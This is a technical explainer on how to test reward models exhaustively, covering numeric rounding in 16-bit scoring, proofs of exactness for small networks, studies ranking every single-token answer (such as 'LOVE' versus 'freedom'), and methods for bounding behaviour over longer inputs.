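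The same study's scores for longer answers fit a number format with smaller steps. Two of them, 9.445 and 9.047, are not multiples of 1/16, but they match 9 + 57/128 and 9 + 6/128. Float16 has steps of 1/128 between 8 and 16, so those searches may have used it. This too is an inference from the printed values. If it is right, small differences between the one-token and multi-token scores could come from the change of format.

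The free constant in the Bradley–Terry formula also affects rounding, because it can shift the scores to a range where representable numbers are spaced differently. One of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward models had an average score of about −30. Near that value, bfloat16 numbers are 1/8 apart, enough to change a predicted preference from 50% to 53%. The spacing could be much finer for the same answers if their scores were centred on zero before the final rounding.

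Converting a bfloat16 score to float32 only appends zero bits, so printing more digits doesn't separate tied scores. Running just the final layer in float32 would break many ties, but some of the new order would be noise, because the hidden state that layer receives already contains rounding errors from every earlier layer.

### When a float32 run is a proof

For some small networks, rounding errors disappear. In *Spec2Weights* (November 2026), Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues studied networks whose weights a language model had written from a plain-language description, without any training. The tasks, such as adding two numbers or finding the day of the week for a date, had known correct answers. The researchers wanted to prove that a network was right on every input when run in the arithmetic it actually used.

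Each unit i in such a network multiplies its inputs x_j by weights W_ij, adds the products and adds a bias b_i. Every float32 number is a whole number times a power of two, so it is possible to write all the products and the bias for a layer as whole-number multiples of one small unit, the layer's grid. Let M_i be the sum of their absolute sizes, counted in that unit:

M_i = Σ_j |W_ij x_j| + |b_i|, in grid units.

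Their first theorem requires that M_i is at most 2^24 (16,777,216) for every unit in every layer and for every input in the domain. Float32 can represent every whole number up to 2^24 exactly, and this remains true after multiplying by a power of two within the format's range. Every product and partial sum is a whole number of grid units and cannot exceed M_i in size, whatever the order of addition, so the computer never has to round.

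For example, with weights of 0.75 and −0.5, inputs of 4 and 6, and a bias of 0.25, the products are 12 and −12 in units of 1/4, and the bias is 1. The total is 1 unit, but M_i is 25. The condition uses absolute values because a partial sum can be larger than the final total.

The outputs of one layer lie on the grid the next layer uses for its inputs. Between layers, these networks replace negative numbers with zero, which requires no rounding. The same argument therefore applies to each layer in turn. If every layer meets the condition, the float32 network gives exactly the results its weights define, and scoring every input in float32 is a proof regardless of the order of addition.

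One of the networks performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers, so it has 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 possible inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked all of them in 4.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, and every answer was correct. The largest M_i was 1,279, about 1/13,000 of the limit. Sampling would have been weaker evidence, because when they changed single weights in their networks, random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that introduced errors.

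Weights such as 0.01 have no short binary form, so M_i becomes huge and the theorem does not apply. For these cases, the researchers use a lemma that bounds the rounding error instead. Let h be the exact outputs of the previous layer, ε the bound on their error, and n the number of inputs to a unit plus one. The error bound for the next layer is

ε_new = |W| ε + γ (|W| (|h| + ε) + |b|), where γ = n·2^(−24) / (1 − n·2^(−24)).

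The first term carries forward the error from earlier layers, and the second allows for new rounding in this layer. The calculation starts with ε = 0 at the input. If the exact final output is further from a decision threshold than the final ε, float32 gives the same decision in every order of addition. For a network that reads Roman numerals, the total error was at most 0.0088 on all 3,999 numerals, well below the 0.5 needed to round to the wrong number.

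The bounds can be much larger than the errors in practice. For a network that calculates income tax, the researchers could guarantee that the error was at most $1.90 for any order of addition. The largest error they measured at any whole-dollar income was $0.18, using their software's order of addition.

Both results require float32 or a wider format, with normal rounding, in every multiplication and addition. This rules out TF32, automatic conversion to float16 or bfloat16, "fast-math" settings that rearrange calculations into lower precision, and two shortcuts for convolutional networks, Winograd and FFT convolution. One network that finds shortest paths is exact in float32 up to a distance of 4,096, but in either 16-bit format it is wrong from the first step. It has to subtract a path length of 5 from 4,096, and float16 cannot represent the result, 4,091. Another network, which measures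 distances in a maze, first fails after 684 steps in float16 and after 88 in bfloat16. In float32, it made no errors in runs of up to 3,000 steps.

### Ranking the scores of a 16-bit reward model

A reward model running in 16 bits fails the theorem's first requirement, and switching to float32 would not be enough. Trained weights differ greatly in size, so a grid fine enough for the smallest would make M_i enormous. Reward models also use exponentials and divisions, whose results generally do not lie on such a grid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not certify any transformer, the type of network used in today's language models and most reward models.

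The lemma also does not cover exponentials, and its bound grows quickly in large networks. Suppose each unit in a layer has 4,096 inputs, with weights that average 0.01 in absolute value. If the incoming errors all have the same bound, the first term alone multiplies that bound by about 41. After ten such layers the factor is about 10^16, so the bound is useless even though the real errors may be tiny.

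A complete run of a large reward model proves which token scored highest in one specific setup: the weights, software version, number format, type and number of GPUs, and how the program batches inputs. Another setup may produce a different top token, and if the top scores are close, neither run shows which token would score highest in exact arithmetic.

To find out how much this matters, a tester can score the whole domain again with a different batch size and preferably on a different type of GPU. Let δ be the largest change in any single score. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2δ between the runs, so a token that leads by more than 2δ in one run also leads in the other. δ only measures the noise between these two setups, and a third could produce a larger change. If the tester reruns only a sample, the full domain may also contain a larger change than the sample shows.

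In the published scores for a reward model built on Llama 3.2, the highest-scoring token is "freedom" at 3.359, followed by two versions of "Freedom" at 3.266 and "LOVE" at 3.250. If δ were 1/64, "freedom" would keep first place because its lead is more than 2δ. If δ were 1/16, any of the four could come first in another run, so the tester should report them as a group without ranking them.

The same rule applies further down the list, where the scores are much closer together. This model's scores range from about 3.36 to −11.44, so if all 128,000 tokens had different scores, neighbours would be about 0.0001 apart on average. That gap is far smaller than the typical bfloat16 noise in the tests by Cooper and colleagues, and only a few times larger than the float32 noise. A tester can still compare groups of tokens, or tokens whose scores are far apart, but should not draw conclusions from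 the order of two neighbouring tokens in the middle.

A count of the answers that score higher than "I don't know" could change in another run, because any answer scoring within 2δ of that reference could move from one side of it to the other. It is best to report three counts: answers more than 2δ above the reference, answers more than 2δ below it, and answers within 2δ of it.

Rerunning the leading group in float32 can show whether a 16-bit result comes from rounding, but the float32 order does not automatically replace the original one. If developers train a language model with the reward model running in bfloat16, the training uses the bfloat16 scores. A tester making claims about that training should run the complete test in bfloat16 and report the float32 results alongside it.

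## What complete rankings of single-token answers have shown

Christian and colleagues (2025) picked ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Nine ranked in the top twenty in January 2025 and had between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. They used each model to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which a single token can sensibly answer.

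### The highest and lowest tokens

The table gives the top token in each complete list. The other figures cover only the tokens that all ten models share.

| Reward model | Top token | Mean score | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | LOVE | 1.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | LOVE | −9.27 | 1.01 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | LOVE | −30.42 | 3.46 | 0.88 |
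| GRM-Gemma2-2B | LOVE | −5.28 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | LIFE | −18.70 | 2.39 | 1.12 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | LOVE | 16.61 | 3.09 | 1.13 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Love | −0.14 | 0.18 | 1.76 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | LOVE | −14.24 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | freedom | −6.78 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | LOVE | 0.03 | under 0.04 | 1.06 |

A form of "love" comes first in eight of the ten lists. Christian and colleagues focus on the two smallest models, GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, both from the same developer. The Gemma-based model ranks "LOVE" first, with a score of 4.562, and "felicity" second, at 4.469. Its top tokens also include "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The Llama-based model ranks "freedom" first, at 3.359, ahead of "LOVE", and also ranks "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience"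 highly. Christian and colleagues see a more individualistic picture of human value in this second list. But GRM-Llama3.2-3B is the only one of the six Llama-based models that ranks "freedom" first.

They also suggest that the Gemma-based model gives more weight to emotional content than to grammar, since it ranks "miraculous" above "miracle". But the gap is 0.016 points, the smallest difference bfloat16 can represent between scores of that size, so this pair is poor evidence.

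The Gemma-based model's lowest-ranked answers are mostly slurs, profanity and words for violence, while the Llama-based model's are mostly fragments of code such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues attribute the first pattern to training for harmlessness and the second to training for helpfulness. However, different training data cannot explain the contrast, because the developer used the same preference data for both models, as Christian and colleagues note in their 2026 follow-up.

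The two models' rankings differ partly because their vocabularies differ. Of the 22 lowest tokens printed for the Llama-based model, 18 are fragments of code. In a second list, restricted to tokens that Llama and Gemma share, code makes up fewer than half of the lowest 20, and words for violence and disease fill much of the rest. Comparing only the complete lists would therefore overstate how differently the two models judge the same words.

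Some high-scoring tokens are unlikely to appear in any benchmark. GRM-Llama3-8B gives its second-highest score to a control token that marks the end of a text, and its top 20 includes "InterruptedException", the name of a programming error.

### Skewed scores

Skewness measures whether a distribution has a longer tail on one side. It is the average of ((r − μ) / σ)³ over all tokens, where r is a token's score, μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation. Cubing preserves the sign of each deviation and gives the most weight to scores far from the mean. Adding a constant to every score or doubling them all leaves skewness unchanged, so testers can compare it between reward models.

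All ten models have positive skew, which means a few tokens score far above the average. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, the highest score is 7.0 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest is only 3.1 below it. The skew varies a lot, though, and one of the Skywork models is almost symmetric, with a skew of 0.07.

Christian and colleagues suggest that positive skew in the scores may suit reinforcement learning, which depends most on distinctions among the highest-scoring answers. Those distinctions would also have to be correct, and the shape of the distribution doesn't show whether they are.

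### How far the models agree

To compare two rankings, Christian and colleagues used Kendall's τ (tau). Take every possible pair of items and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, C, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, D. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated ones are close to 0. The share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, so a τ of 0.5 means that they agree on 75% of pairs.

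Every pair of reward models had a positive τ on the token rankings, but some agreed much more than others. Christian and colleagues tried to predict the amount of agreement from four kinds of similarity: whether two models had the same base model (the language model that the developer started from), whether they had the same developer, how close they were in size, and how close they were on the RewardBench leaderboard. They calculated the last of these as

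1 / (1 + difference in rank),

which gives 0.5 for neighbours on the leaderboard and 0.1 for models nine places apart.

In the 2026 follow-up, each of the four kinds of similarity predicted agreement on its own. When all four were included in one regression, leaderboard similarity was by far the strongest predictor. The best regression used only leaderboard similarity (coefficient 0.69) and the base model (0.05), which together accounted for 80% of the variation in τ. The base model alone accounted for 27%.

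The 80% figure warrants some caution because ten models form only 45 distinct pairs, and these are not independent, since each model appears in nine of them. Christian and colleagues also do not state whether they excluded comparisons of each model with itself. Those comparisons have a correlation of 1 and a similarity of 1 on every measure, so including them would raise R² without adding information about different models.

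They conclude that reward models seem to inherit quirks from their base models. The regression is weak support for this, since a shared base model raises the predicted τ by only 0.05, and the effect was not significant at the 5% level with all four factors included. The experiments they published the following year are much better evidence.

Two models can agree on most pairs of tokens and still differ on a sensitive topic. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found that a model may avoid some stereotypes while reinforcing others, and that a single overall bias score can hide this.

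### Asking for the best and the worst

Christian and colleagues repeated the complete run with two more prompts, which asked for "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". They then matched tokens to two published word lists that label words as positive or negative. One list also grades the strength of the sentiment from −5 to 5.

For the "greatest" prompt, scores rose with positive sentiment, and they rose faster among positive words than among negative ones, so the scores of "good" and "superb" differed more than those of "bad" and "horrific". Eight of the ten models showed this pattern for "greatest" and nine showed it for "best". For "worst", the pattern reversed on average, with larger differences among negative words, but only five models showed the reversal individually.

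Christian and colleagues compare this to a known effect in people, who pay more attention to an option's advantages when choosing what to accept and to its drawbacks when choosing what to reject. They add that developers usually ask judges which of two answers is better rather than which is worse, and that this may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. They did not test this by training a model on judgments of which answer is worse.

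There may also be a simpler explanation. Every negative word is a wrong answer to a question about the best thing ever, so there is little reason for a good reward model to score them differently, though there is reason to score "love" and "pleasant" differently. The results show that sensitivity depends on the prompt, but this need not be a fault.

None of the ten models reversed its ranking when the prompt changed from "best" to "worst", as a model that treated the two as exact opposites would. Many tokens, including fragments of code, scored low for both prompts. A few scored high for both, including "subjective", "depends" and "impossible", which avoid the question.

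### Common words

Reward models also tended to give higher scores to more frequent English words. Positive words are more common than negative ones, which could alone explain this, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis with an adjustment for sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant preference for frequent words.

| Prompt | Before the adjustment | After the adjustment |
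|---|---|---|
| best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment explains most of the effect for "best" but none of it for "worst". The authors call the remainder a "mere-exposure effect", after the finding that people come to like things they have seen often. They suspect it comes from the base model, which learned to predict text and therefore gives common words high probabilities. Adjusting for sentiment does not rule out another explanation, that frequent words may be clearer answers than rare ones.

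### Comparison with human votes

Christian and colleagues separately tested whether the rankings match what people think, using the volunteers' votes on EloEverything, which the site converts into ratings with the Elo system from chess. They changed the prompt to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and scored each item on the site as an answer, including multi-word items. They give the number of items as 7,530 in most places and 7,350 in one, which is probably a typo.

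The average τ between a reward model and the volunteers was 0.29, ranging from 0.22 to 0.39. A typical model therefore put about 64% of pairs in the same order as the volunteers, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed considerably more with one another. The average τ between two models was 0.55, which means they put about 78% of pairs in the same order.

Noise in the votes lowers the τ between model and human rankings, so even a perfect model of the volunteers' preferences would score below 1. Items appeared in 479 comparisons on average, but some appeared in only six, too few for a reliable rating.

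Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first. GRM-Llama3-8B ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked "Gödel, Escher, Bach", a book about minds and mathematics, first. All ten score highly on the same benchmark, so a developer choosing between them by leaderboard position alone would not have expected such different top answers.

The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while its mean rank across the models was 320, still within the top 5%. The gap was much larger for "Electronics" (78th for the volunteers and 3,966th for the models) and "Human sexual activity" (45th and 5,913th). Christian and colleagues suggest that models trained on text may undervalue physical experience. For sex, they point to training that discourages harmful content.

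Agreement was also lower at the bottom of the human ranking. The average τ was 0.19 among the volunteers' top 100 items and 0.08 among their bottom 100. Most models placed "The Holocaust", which the volunteers ranked last, well above the bottom. With only 100 items, chance alone gives τ a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the difference between 0.19 and 0.08 is suggestive at best.

### Words for groups of people

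The volunteers ranked "Black people" at about 203, while the models ranked it at 6,591 on average. The complete token rankings show a similar pattern, with a word for Black people among the lowest-ranked tokens in one of the two GRM models and words for gay people among the lowest in the other.

Christian and colleagues think the training data is the likely cause. Words for minority groups often appear in hateful or unsafe responses, which judges reject. A reward model could learn to give the words themselves low scores, whatever the context. Hate-speech filters have similarly flagged harmless sentences because they contain a word such as "Muslim".

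This remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not count how often these words occur in rejected and chosen responses, or retrain a model without the suspect examples. They note that poor documentation makes it hard to trace any behaviour to a particular part of the training.

One of their own tables supports part of the explanation. It ranks tokens by the sum of their scores for "best" and "worst". A model biased against a group might be expected to score its name low for "best" and high for "worst". For GRM-Gemma2-2B, many group names are near the bottom of the combined list, so they score low for both. These names include words for Germans and white people as well as for Jewish, black and Asian people. This looks more like a general tendency to score group names low than bias against particular groups.

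Low scores for these groups can still do harm, because a language model trained on them could learn to leave the groups out of its answers. Christian and colleagues therefore call the result "linguistic erasure". But any group's name is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and the low scores do not show how the reward model would score a sensible paragraph about the same people.

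### Agency and communion

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" came from two models and one prompt. In January 2026, Christian and colleagues published a larger test of whether the base model caused the contrast, using the same ten reward models and the word lists for agency (individual goals) and communion (relationships with others).

They wrote 54 prompts, half positive and half negative, by varying three parts of the question. Each positive prompt asked for the "greatest", "best" or "most good" thing "ever", "in the world" or "of all time", and included one of three requests for a single word. They scored only the listed words, not every token. The main text gives the length of the agency and communion list as 263 words, but an appendix describes the list as 162 nouns.

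For positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For negative prompts, both differences reversed. The reversal shows that the rankings depend on what the words mean in the context of the question. A bias toward the word "success" itself would raise its rank for both kinds of prompt.

The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a d of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower group about 61% of the time. The two families do differ, but they overlap a great deal.

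The difference is also relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring shared tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The second word list, on moral concerns, gave less consistent results. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed for negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, which suggests that the models' rankings may depend on the words themselves rather than on the values behind them.

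### Tracing the difference to the language models

If a reward model inherits this tendency, the language model it came from should already have it. Christian and colleagues compared how likely Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B were to answer with each of the 82 nouns found in both vocabularies. The same split appeared in the instruction-tuned versions and in the earlier versions that had only learned to predict text, so it existed before anyone trained these models on human preferences.

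They also turned the difference between two language models into a score for every token. The formula for the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning from human feedback links a model's old and new probabilities to the reward. Solving it for the reward, up to a constant c(x) for each prompt, gives

r(x, y) = β × log(new probability of y / old probability of y) + c(x).

This equation applies to any two language models that give every token a nonzero probability, even if the new model did not come from the old one. It describes the reward that would turn the old model into the new one.

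In practice, the log-ratio gives absurd results for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose the first model gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and the second gives it one in a billion. The natural log of the ratio is 6.9. If "Freedom" goes from 5% to 50%, the log-ratio is only 2.3, although this is a far larger change in behaviour. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

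MWLR = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

In the example, "Freedom" now scores 0.63 and the junk token about 0.000000003. Swapping the two models changes the sign of every score, so it reverses the ranking.

To test the MWLR, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, the MWLR ranked all ten words in the top ten. It matched or beat the other measures they tried, though weighting by the second model's probability alone worked equally well. The test was fairly easy, since the copy had learned to say exactly those words.

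Of all the tokens shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score for the change from Gemma to Llama, at 0.504. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.386, just above a symbol for bold text. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion.

The gap generally grew with model size, but the MWLR also rises when a model becomes more confident in its favourite answer, so larger models may not differ more in their values. The comparison is also limited because several high-ranking tokens, such as "Har" and "Lib", are probably the beginnings of longer words, and the test does not include the full answers.

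### Reward models trained on the same data

Similar patterns in a language model and its reward model do not prove that one caused the other. To get stronger evidence, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data, loss function and training settings. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

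When the two models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved versions but did not close, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The models moved towards each other: the Gemma-based model raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy".

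The amount of data mattered more than its source. The researchers also trained models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second collection, Unified Feedback. About 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of the gap between Llama and Gemma. This is more than Skywork used for its popular Llama-based model, though some developers use far more.

More training data did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. A reward model trained from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its difference from the Llama-based model persisted at 106,000 comparisons, and with the Skywork data it seemed to widen during training. The two GRM models also still differ strikingly, although their developer trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training includes an extra term that preserves the base model's ability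 to write text, which may also preserve its preferences.

Because the data and settings were the same, the difference must come from the starting models. This is the strongest result in either study, but it doesn't identify which part of the starting model is responsible, since Llama and Gemma differ in size, vocabulary, design and training text. The training method could also matter. To save computation, the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains small matrices added to the network and leaves its original weights fixed. Training all the weights might erase more of the base model's influence. The researchers also used fixed random seeds, which make a run repeatable but don't show how much the gap would vary with other seeds.

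A tester could now repeat the comparison on stronger models. The Skywork-Reward-V2 series includes reward models built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and trained with the same pipeline. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the series' Llama-based model led RewardBench 2 at the time.

### The dispute over one-word answers

People rarely ask a chatbot for a one-word opinion about the greatest thing ever. Reward models learn mostly from longer responses, so a single token is an unusual input, and its score may not predict how the same word would affect a full answer. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) also found long nonsense responses that scored very high although their shorter opening pieces scored low.

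Christian and colleagues accepted much of this in 2025. They wrote that using single-token answers strongly limits interpretation and that they had not formally tested framing or agreement with people on longer responses. They also did not know how the rankings would affect a language model in training, where its existing probabilities and the KL penalty also influence what it learns.

The follow-up addresses some of these doubts. The split between agency and communion holds across 54 prompts, so it does not depend on one choice of words, although the prompts are close variations on two questions. The split also appears in the base models and in the controlled training runs, so it is unlikely to be an accident of strange inputs. A one-word test can evidently detect something about where a reward model came from.

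It is not yet known whether this bias affects ordinary answers. Christian and colleagues write that it appears in the behaviour of language models trained with these reward models, but their evidence is that the highest-scoring tokens differ. They did not train a language model with any of the reward models and compare its answers. They also cite the longer sequences from their 2025 searches as preliminary evidence that the patterns extend beyond one token. Those searches covered only one reward model, so they cannot show that Llama-based and Gemma-based models differ on longer answers.

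Elle (2026), a co-author of the follow-up, applied the method to dialect in *The Dialect Tax*, testing ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, including some built on Qwen 3. Elle took matched texts in standard American English and other dialects, mainly African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and collected the tokens that occurred only in the dialect versions, such as "wanna", or only in the standard versions, such as "Calculate". Each token then served as the answer to a slightly altered "greatest thing ever" prompt.

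The dialect tokens scored 0.55 points higher on average, or 0.27 standard deviations after adjusting for each model's scale. But the models did not consistently favour dialect when Elle presented full reasoning problems in both standard English and AAVE, with the same correct answer after each version. The average gap ranged from 0.48 points in favour of standard English in one model to 0.22 points in favour of AAVE in another. Pooled over the models, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for AAVE on planning problems.

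Elle concludes that preferences for isolated tokens can differ from preferences in full context. That would make a token ranking an unreliable way to predict how a model treats dialect.

Apart from length, however, the tests differ in that the token test compares different answers to one prompt, while the reasoning test compares the same answer across different prompts. Each gap in the reasoning test therefore includes the difference between the two prompts' free constants. The token groups also differ in meaning, and "wanna" may score higher than "Calculate" as the greatest thing ever for reasons unrelated to dialect. A more direct test would score complete answers to one prompt in both dialects and check whether the reward model favours the same dialect as it does with single words.

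## Covering longer inputs without scoring each one

Scoring every single-token answer takes seconds, but each extra token multiplies the work by the vocabulary size v, so there are v^L answers of L tokens to score. To make a claim about all longer answers, a tester needs some structure in the inputs or the network that lets one calculation replace many separate scores. Without that structure, the tester can only make a weaker claim.

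### How fast the count grows

Suppose one machine scores 10,000 answers a second. A reward model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and each one-token answer adds itself and a closing token to the cached prefix. The machine must therefore perform about 320 trillion operations a second, which a single modern data-centre GPU can do. Scoring a two-token answer takes about as much computation if the program also caches the results for each first token.

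| Answer length | Sequences, v = 128,000 | Time | Sequences, v = 256,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 | 13 seconds | 256,000 | 26 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 16.4 billion | 19 days | 65.5 billion | 76 days |
| 3 tokens | 2.1 × 10^15 | 6,600 years | 1.7 × 10^16 | 53,000 years |

The work splits easily between machines, so a thousand of them could score every pair in 27 minutes for the smaller vocabulary and in under two hours for the larger one. At two bytes per score, the results for the smaller vocabulary would take up 33 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

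Scoring every three-token sequence would take the same thousand machines 6.6 years with the smaller vocabulary or 53 years with the larger one. Even 100,000 machines would need more than three weeks for one prompt with the smaller vocabulary.

Nobody seems to have published a complete run over all token pairs for a reward model, though one is feasible for a single prompt. Christian and colleagues scored every single-token answer but used a search for longer ones. Scoring every possible whole response is not feasible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the v^L count as a reason why the exact probability of a harmful output is generally infeasible to compute.

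### Merging equivalent inputs

Software testers have long reduced such counts by running one input from each group of equivalent inputs. *Automatic Testing of Software with Structurally Complex Inputs* (Marinov, 2005) describes Korat, a tool for bounded exhaustive testing, which means testing every valid input up to a chosen size. The programmer sets the size limit and writes a short check that accepts valid inputs, such as well-formed trees, and Korat generates every input within the limit that passes.

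If the check rejects a candidate after reading only some of its fields, Korat skips every other candidate with the same values in those fields, because the check would reject those too. Korat also generates only one input from each group that differs only in which memory object sits where. For example, a binary tree with three nodes can have five shapes, and three objects can fill the nodes of each shape in six ways. Five tests cover all 30 arrangements because the program's behaviour should depend only on the shape and the stored values.

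Neural networks sometimes allow a far larger reduction in the number of checks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified a network that chooses a route for each of the 2^32 possible 32-bit internet addresses. They checked 2^20 patterns, about a million, in 23 seconds, so each pattern covers 4,096 addresses. Routing rules usually depend only on the leading bits of an address, so the last 12 bits probably have no effect on this network.

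They also certified a network that checks 16-digit card numbers. The rule doubles every second digit, replaces any result above 9 with the sum of its two digits, then adds up all 16 values and accepts the number if the total is divisible by 10. Each position contributes between 0 and 9, so the total lies between 0 and 144. The network's hidden units all receive this total, and its output depends on nothing else.

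A program can therefore process the positions one by one and keep only the totals possible so far. There are 10 possible totals after the first digit, at most 19 after the second and 145 after the last. Running the rest of the network once for each of the 145 totals covers all 10^16 card numbers, and the whole calculation took about 0.1 seconds. The researchers also found that a network that finds genes in DNA has only three reachable states, so checking every transition between them covers DNA sequences of any length.

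This method needs a network in which many input beginnings lead to exactly the same internal state. The networks Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied have few active units and mostly simple weights, which keeps the number of states small. A transformer's state includes thousands of numbers per layer for every token so far, so two different beginnings almost never produce the same state.

A tester can therefore safely merge reward model inputs only if they become identical before they reach the network. If the software converts answers to text and tokenizes them again, the pair "free" and "dom" may become the single token "freedom", and the tester can drop the pair. But testing all three-token answers would still be infeasible, because even if 99% of the sequences dropped out, scoring the rest would take one machine 66 years.

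### Proofs from a model's internals

A tester who understands how a network computes its answer can sometimes prove a claim about every input with much less work than running each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all. The researchers trained 151 such models from different random starting points, and the average accuracy over all inputs was 0.9992.

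Inspecting the weights revealed a simple method. Each model has one attention head, the part of a transformer that takes a weighted average of information from different positions. A number's weight in this average is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, so the largest number dominates. The head copies that number to the output. Other parts of the model, such as a direct path from the last number to the output, have little effect.

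The researchers used this description to write proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs. The table gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations for some of these proofs and the average accuracy they guarantee across the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 |
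| Sub-cubic, without a correction for shared variables | 2^21 | 0.349 |

The cubic proof, so called because its number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, relies on the weighted average. For example, the input 12, 50, 7, 30 has 50 as its largest number and 30 as its last. The model's output for it lies roughly between its outputs for simpler inputs such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must be right on the original. The proof therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, and takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

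This guarantee is weaker than one from scoring every input. If the model fails on one of the simpler inputs, the proof counts the original as a failure even if the model gets the original right. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. A guarantee of 0.9531 allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers, while the models made about 13,000 on average.

Sub-cubic proofs give looser bounds because they take the worst case of each part of the network separately. Suppose the output is f(y) + g(y, z), where f is 5 when y = 1 and −5 when y = 2, and g is within 0.1 of −5 when y = 1 and within 0.1 of 5 when y = 2. The two parts nearly cancel, so the sum never falls below −0.1. But the separate minimums, −5 and −5.1, only guarantee that the sum is at least −10.1. No input reaches −10.1, because y would have to be 2 in f and 1 in g.

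Gross and colleagues correct for this by moving the average of g for each y into f before taking the minimums. The example then gives exactly −0.1. In their experiments, the correction doubled the guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

Small approximation errors cause a similar problem. Some of the proofs replace a large matrix with a simple approximation and bound the error. When a proof uses several approximations in a row, it has to allow for every error pushing in the worst direction, although real errors mostly don't. In one variant, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0000034. Gross and colleagues regard this build-up of errors as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

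The method could in principle work on reward models even though nobody has a list of correct rewards, because the proofs can bound the average of any quantity over the inputs, including the share of answers that outscore "I don't know". Current computing power might also be enough. By the researchers' formula, a cubic proof for four tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000 would take about 3 × 10^17 operations, or roughly 14 minutes at the speed assumed above.

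Applying this method to a reward model would require a description of the network accurate enough to use in a proof, which is still missing. The models in this study have one layer, one attention head and a hidden state of 32 numbers, with none of the feed-forward or normalisation layers found in a real reward model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use the approach, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a better explanation gives a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof.

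### Discarding whole branches

All sequences of a given length form a tree that branches on the first token, then the second, and so on. A branch-and-bound search keeps the best complete sequence found so far. If it can show that no continuation of a prefix scores higher than that sequence, it discards the whole branch without losing the optimum.

Exact search works this way in machine translation. A translation model gives each next token a probability, and the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. None of these is above zero, so adding a token cannot raise the total. Once the search has found a complete translation at −8, it can discard any partial translation at −9, along with all its continuations.

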